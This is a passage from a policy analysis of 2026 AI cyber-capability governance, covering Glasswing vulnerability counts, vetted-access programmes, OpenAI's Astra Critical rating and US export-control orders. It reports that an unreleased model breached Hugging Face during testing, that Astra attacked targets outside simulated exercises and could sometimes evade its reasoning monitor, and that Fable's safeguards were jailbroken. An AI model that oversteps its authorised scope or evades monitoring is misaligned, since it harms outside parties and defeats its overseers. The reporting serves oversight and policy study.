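The public record is clearest for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard.

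| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Critics use a lower figure for repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. His own article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

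Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. That total had also grown much faster than the ledger's total. It was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers had patched another 208 flaws by November.

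VulnCheck also misread the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by promoting its products. But even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

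The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that reached maintainers had not been through this review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. Curl may be unusual, but Garrity found a broader sign of exaggeration. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

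VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue of software flaws, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. The low number could also be consistent with defenders fixing the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the programme.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", much as critics had said of GPT-2. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence for a large advance is much stronger than in 2019, since maintainers have confirmed and fixed hundreds of flaws. But AISI's tests also placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above the earlier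 trend, which supports Schneier's point about Anthropic's rivals and suggests that Anthropic's lead was short.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic therefore publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was important. The dashboard does not include repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

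### Why repair is slow

Anthropic's dashboard listed 97 patches on 22 May, according to a copy quoted by Openwall (2026). The count rose to 629 by November, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will decide some bugs don't need fixing. Many reports are also recent, but new ones are arriving much faster than maintainers are fixing old ones.

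People have to check that each flaw is real, design a fix that doesn't break anything else and test it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. In a passage from its May update reposted by skybrian, Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, so they don't have to wait for Anthropic's manual checks but take on more of the work.

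AI can both find flaws and write patches. CyberScoop reports that people used Claude Security, a product built on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This is encouraging only if the patches work. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws and found that they rarely fixed one completely. The models often blocked one route to a flaw and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about simple bugs, but they suggest that skilled engineers will still have to review important repairs.

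Money could help with this. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic created a $35 million fund in August for repairing open-source software. But the fund consists of credits for using Claude, and a project short of experienced reviewers may need money for wages more than credits.

### From chosen partners to vetted users

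Releasing a model only to listed partners excludes most security professionals. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore moved towards vetted access, which many more professionals can apply for.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The general public gets models with the usual safeguards, while researchers and organisations that OpenAI has vetted can use models that help more with security work. In June, OpenAI announced a related effort, Project Daybreak, to work with a group of partners to find and repair flaws. It later also limited access to its Astra model.

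What a user can do depends heavily on their tier. In OpenAI's figures from August, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available to vetted users, completed 95.0% of sensitive requests, while the safeguarded model for ordinary users completed 1.5%. Safeguards this strict stop many attackers, but they also stop any defender who hasn't been vetted. GPT-5.6-Cyber itself provides little protection against misuse, so a criminal who passed the identity check or stole an approved account would face few obstacles beyond monitoring.

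Anthropic has a similar programme, which it expanded to three tiers in October. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
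| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details. The Red Team tier also requires evidence of offensive security work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and applicants must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team responses. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier.

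Every tier still prohibits extortion, physical damage and attacks that knock services offline. Anthropic generally keeps records of what participants do and can withdraw their access. These controls make vetted access much easier to correct than the release of GPT-2, but they depend on the company noticing misuse before it does serious damage.

### Who gets protected first

All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and most were very large companies. Starting with them makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, because they maintain software used worldwide. It does less for a hospital with an old, custom-built records system or a small software company outside the United States. Organizations like these have to wait for access while the same abilities spread to attackers.

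Early access is also valuable commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a competitor without the model may find fewer flaws and lose customers. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access and calls the two AI companies "kingmakers". A developer in this position might favour large customers or political allies, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did. Partners that depend on the model could also be reluctant to criticise its developer.

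Well before Glasswing, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not fear losing it for publishing unflattering results. A similar board could decide which defenders get early access, publishing its criteria, reserving places for small organisations and hearing appeals. It would need to work quickly, because a few months of argument could use up the defenders' whole head start. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but for now it decides on most applications itself. It reviews those for the Specialized tier with the US government, which began restricting the release of some models in June.

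## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold for cyber capability

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its own policy did not require it to. OpenAI faced a similar choice four months later, but its safety framework did cover the danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. It paused some of its work on the model and decided on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. It released Astra on 3 September but withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users.

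### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI research that speeds up AI development. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

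For cyber capability, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.

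The level determines when safeguards must be ready. For a High model, OpenAI must secure the weights during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. A model that can break into well-protected systems may do damage while its developer is still testing it, and anyone who stole it would have a version without filters.

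OpenAI had not settled what those development safeguards would be. Its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that this standard was still missing. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, after the first warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

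### From the first warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. Acting at this point gave it the kind of buffer Karnofsky had recommended for cases where tests can't settle the question.

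OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House, and says OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

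OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first notice. The threshold may have delayed the release by much less than that, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have needed some of the time for ordinary testing.

### Two causes for the pauses

During a test shortly before the first notice about Astra, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The same paper discusses the warning about Astra, so the pause and the warning are easy to confuse.

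| What stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stricter safety and security requirements for training | 28 August |
| Internal Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Possible Critical capability | In stages, with much still paused on 18 August |
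| Release of Astra | Possible Critical capability | 3 September |

Only the last two rows are clear evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions the pause alongside the Critical finding and describes it as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. But OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure. The causes overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

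Monitoring shows how the two sets of rules fit together. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. On 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

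Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asks whether the company acted too late, since its containment had already failed. The incident exposes a weakness in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so a model below that level had already harmed an outside company during development. Strict safeguards for internal testing may need to start at a lower threshold.

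### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that Astra may have seen material about these old flaws in training, which could have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different old one and used that instead.

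OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in the same software, all of which had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate was 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, reached at most 5.5%.

The fall from 100% to 31.5% does not measure contamination alone, because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on each attempt at every recent flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 85% of the time (1 − 0.685⁵). The real figure would be lower, since some flaws are much harder than others, but repeated attempts could account for much of the gap.

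While working on the recent flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI was reporting both vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers when it announced the result.

The expert assessments bear more directly on the first condition for Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that this copy lacked some of the released version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, and it did so in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

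However, two systems are not "many", and the outside evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra also found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and a less cautious company could have used that result to argue that Astra's capability was still only High.

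OpenAI also didn't say what scores on its cyber tests would suggest that a model had crossed a threshold, although the system card does this for each biology test. For cyber, the card gives only the results and the company's conclusion. Outsiders can therefore see that Astra was much more capable than GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, but they can't tell where between the two the threshold lies.

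### The safeguards on the released model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI generated the requests by attacking earlier models. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

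These figures describe the model without its other safeguards. In the released product, classifiers check requests and answers, and a second model examines anything suspicious and can block it. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a version that refuses more. Monitoring for these accounts also uses more context, because an attacker can spread a harmful project over several innocent-looking conversations.

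OpenAI added a separate monitor to catch Astra doing things its user did not authorise. The monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause the work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to. This weakness matters less for detecting misuse, because the user's requests are also evidence.

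At launch, Astra could help the public with defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but not with writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its vetted access programme.

When users asked for an exploit to demonstrate that a flaw was real, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences, ordinary Astra completed 7.4% and Daybreak Blue 76.9%. Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, so even vetted users did not have access to all of the model's capabilities.

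OpenAI admitted that these limits would stop some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company also expected false alarms in tasks unrelated to security, especially when an agent works for a long time.

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High and gave them the previous generation's safeguards instead of Astra's stricter ones. Vetted Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from both models for authorised defensive work. A week later, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, each with its own cloud computer. This let people leave a Critical model working unattended less than four weeks after its release, although OpenAI tested the agents separately and kept Astra's cyber restrictions in place.

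### What outside testers examined

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release. The system card summarises their work, much of which concerned dangers other than cyber misuse.

| Tester | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Ability to attack software, hardware and networks | 86 of 226 real-world challenges solved, none on a fully hardened target |
| Four private security-testing firms | Ways around the safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
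| SecureBio | Biological ability and refusals | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | 8.5% estimated success over 15 attempts, down from 27.0% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised attacks by the model, and how easily it could evade monitoring | Some attacks on outside targets in simulation |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Little misconduct, but the model often suspected a test |

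The four firms provide the most relevant evidence about misuse. They could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, so they had a better chance of finding weaknesses than an ordinary attacker. But OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model able to perform the tasks well. OpenAI had even more access in its own searches, and it did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. It added protections against these and continued testing.

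Apollo Research had only three days for its work and concluded that the low rate of misconduct was not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute did not have time to complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks. In the institute's simulated cyber challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more clearly.

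Irregular measured what Astra could do, and the four firms looked for ways around its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough for that level of ability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed an internal report and made a recommendation, and senior management made the decision. The board can reverse such a decision, but management can act without waiting for the advisory group.

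### Would the 2023 rules have allowed the release?

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI used it to rate each model before and after safeguards.

| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025, used for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First condition for Critical cyber capability | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
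| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then sufficient safeguards during development |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Checking safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard separately |
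| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible |

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary comparing the framework's two versions, summarises the old Critical level as "do not train further". On that reading, OpenAI would have had to abandon Astra. The 2023 text was milder, because it had OpenAI assess the risk that remained after safeguards, which could include restricting a model to trusted users.

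Astra might not have been Critical under the 2023 version of the first condition. It failed on most of its attempts at the 20 recent flaws, far short of exploiting all software. It could still have met the second condition, which OpenAI did not change. If it met neither condition, it would have been High, which in 2023 included models that could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help.

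Either way, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium. A Medium model could make skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at important tasks. The public version, which completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits, might well have qualified as Medium. The Daybreak Blue version completed 92%, so OpenAI would have needed to argue that vetting its users reduced the risk enough.

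Repeating a capability test on a safeguarded model can also make the model look safer than it is. A model that refuses every question gets a very low score, but a user with a good jailbreak can still get the answers. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025, calling it "flawed". But the 2023 version set a level that the safeguarded model had to reach, whereas "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to judgment.

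The earlier rules were stricter about timing and outside checks. They required safeguards to be in place by the time a model became Critical, but OpenAI was still adding them in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already be Critical. The 2023 document gave an example in which staff forecast Critical cyber risk six months ahead. In that example, OpenAI stopped developing the model until it had safeguards, and independent auditors, if qualified ones existed, confirmed that the safeguards were sufficient before the model could become Critical.

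The 2023 text would therefore probably have allowed a release much like the one in September, but OpenAI would have had to prepare earlier and seek an independent audit. The 2025 revision made the Critical level easier to reach and defined the conditions for leaving it less clearly.

### How much the threshold constrained OpenAI

Astra is better evidence for safety frameworks than Mythos Preview, because OpenAI had written the relevant rule years earlier. OpenAI announced an awkward finding before it was certain, held back work on its most capable model, and accepted extra costs and unhappy customers. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI admits the change and stays the more careful of the two. OpenAI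 justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on this provision.

But the rule required less than the word "halt" suggests. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August because it met the new security rules. OpenAI could also end a halt by specifying its own standard. When it formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the formal rating did not lead to a halt.

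The usual objection to self-set thresholds applies here with some force, because OpenAI chose the level, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. OpenAI did rate Astra Critical, which counts against the suspicion that it would simply rate a dangerous model lower. But the rating delayed it by a few weeks at most, and a company might be less willing to acknowledge that a model had reached a threshold if doing so meant a year's delay. The announcement also advertised how capable the model was, as critics had said of the GPT-2 announcement.

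Under a stricter arrangement, OpenAI would publish its pass marks and safeguard standards before testing the next model, and someone outside the company would decide whether it had met them. The US government was developing its own process for evaluating models before release when OpenAI made its first announcement about Astra.

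## The US government's release restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how to release Mythos Preview and Astra. Between those two launches, in June 2026, the US government intervened twice. It sent Anthropic an order that led the company to take two new models offline three days after their release, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. Both interventions came within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump had ruled out licensing AI models.

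### The executive order of 2 June

The federal government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since its early days. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

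After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials wanted a more formal process but disagreed about how strict to make it. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him as saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows at most 30 days.

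The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

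The order ties the 30 days to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a company gave the government a model on 1 September, shared it with partners on 1 October and launched it publicly on 1 November, the government's 30 days would end on 1 October, a month before the public launch.

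The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. This addresses the problem that slowed Project Glasswing, where maintainers could not keep up with the reports. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons, so a model could help someone make one and still not be a covered frontier model.

One clause states that the section on new models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute. Critics also doubted that the rest was fully voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline to hand over a model but not the label, which the NSA assigns using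 a benchmark they can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the NSA has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with weaker filters, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

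At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

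In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the bypass, which it considered minor. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Government and private teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

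The company later tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could already get the same help from other models.

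Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. As a rough illustration, if a developer received 20 reports of narrow jailbreaks a year and each led to a suspension of that length, its model would be offline for 360 days.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those conditions.

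### The government's side

The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that report is correct, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they issued an order.

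Officials feared that hostile users, including military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, would get past the filters and use the abilities they were meant to block. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. When someone finds a hole in the filters within three days of launch, a cautious official may reasonably worry about who will find a larger one and how soon. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the outcome in Fortune (2026), saying the department had protected security while keeping America ahead in AI.

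The government did not publish a technical case, so nearly all the public evidence about how serious the bypass was comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor. Amazon's report might contain something that Anthropic played down in its summary, or officials might have known of other attempts to bypass the filters. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the report or the government's analysis.

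### Why the legal basis was new

Export controls usually stop goods, software or technical knowledge from reaching particular countries or buyers. The Commerce Department can apply them to a single company by privately sending it an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for exports that previously didn't need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, but had never issued one nearly as broad as the Anthropic directive.

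The law firm Mayer Brown gives the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

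Neither provision had been used in this way before. When someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only its answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or underlying technology. Companies had relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when it sent the letter. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

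The department also appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. A rule issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered only model weights. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter's licence requirement applied to foreign nationals of every country.

There is a good practical argument for controlling remote access. An attacker who wants working exploit code doesn't need the weights if the model will write the code over the internet, so a rule that only stops the weights from leaving the country would miss much of the danger. But this is a reason for Congress to extend the law, and doesn't show that the department already had the authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

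Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route under the existing export regulations. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control in a temporary category the regulations already contain. All developers would then know what brings a model under the control.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to offer Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

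The version with weaker safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. This order made sense because officials had worried about who might be using the model, and a list of known organisations addressed that concern better than filters could. The list also resembled Anthropic's own approach to Mythos Preview.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker. But even the industry's best safeguards may be inadequate for its most dangerous model,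 and outsiders can't tell whether these were adequate without CAISI's own results.

The dispute was over one bypass, but Lutnick attached broader, continuing conditions that also covered future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to test them.

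The shutdown also hurt defenders, because the approved organisations went two weeks without Mythos 5. Foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. In late June, two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because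 the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access. OpenAI proposed names and the government responded to them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve customers individually.

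OpenAI's safety framework did not require these restrictions. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was below the Critical threshold that Astra later reached. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found starting points for an attack but did not produce a working exploit. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a broad release, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users.

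CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

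The official was probably right about the law. The June order created no duty to wait, and nobody has identified another rule that would have stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. Critics were concerned with what would have happened after a launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of a "backdoor licensing regime". The complaint also came from the right, where the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said events had confirmed its earlier warning that the voluntary programme would become compulsory preapproval.

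OpenAI accepted terms that it publicly disliked two weeks after a competitor's models had gone offline, which gives the critics some support. However, it had been working with the administration since before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation. The threat probably had its greatest effect on the terms OpenAI accepted. A company that expected a staggered launch might still have refused to submit its customers' names if refusing had carried no risk.

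### The review process by December

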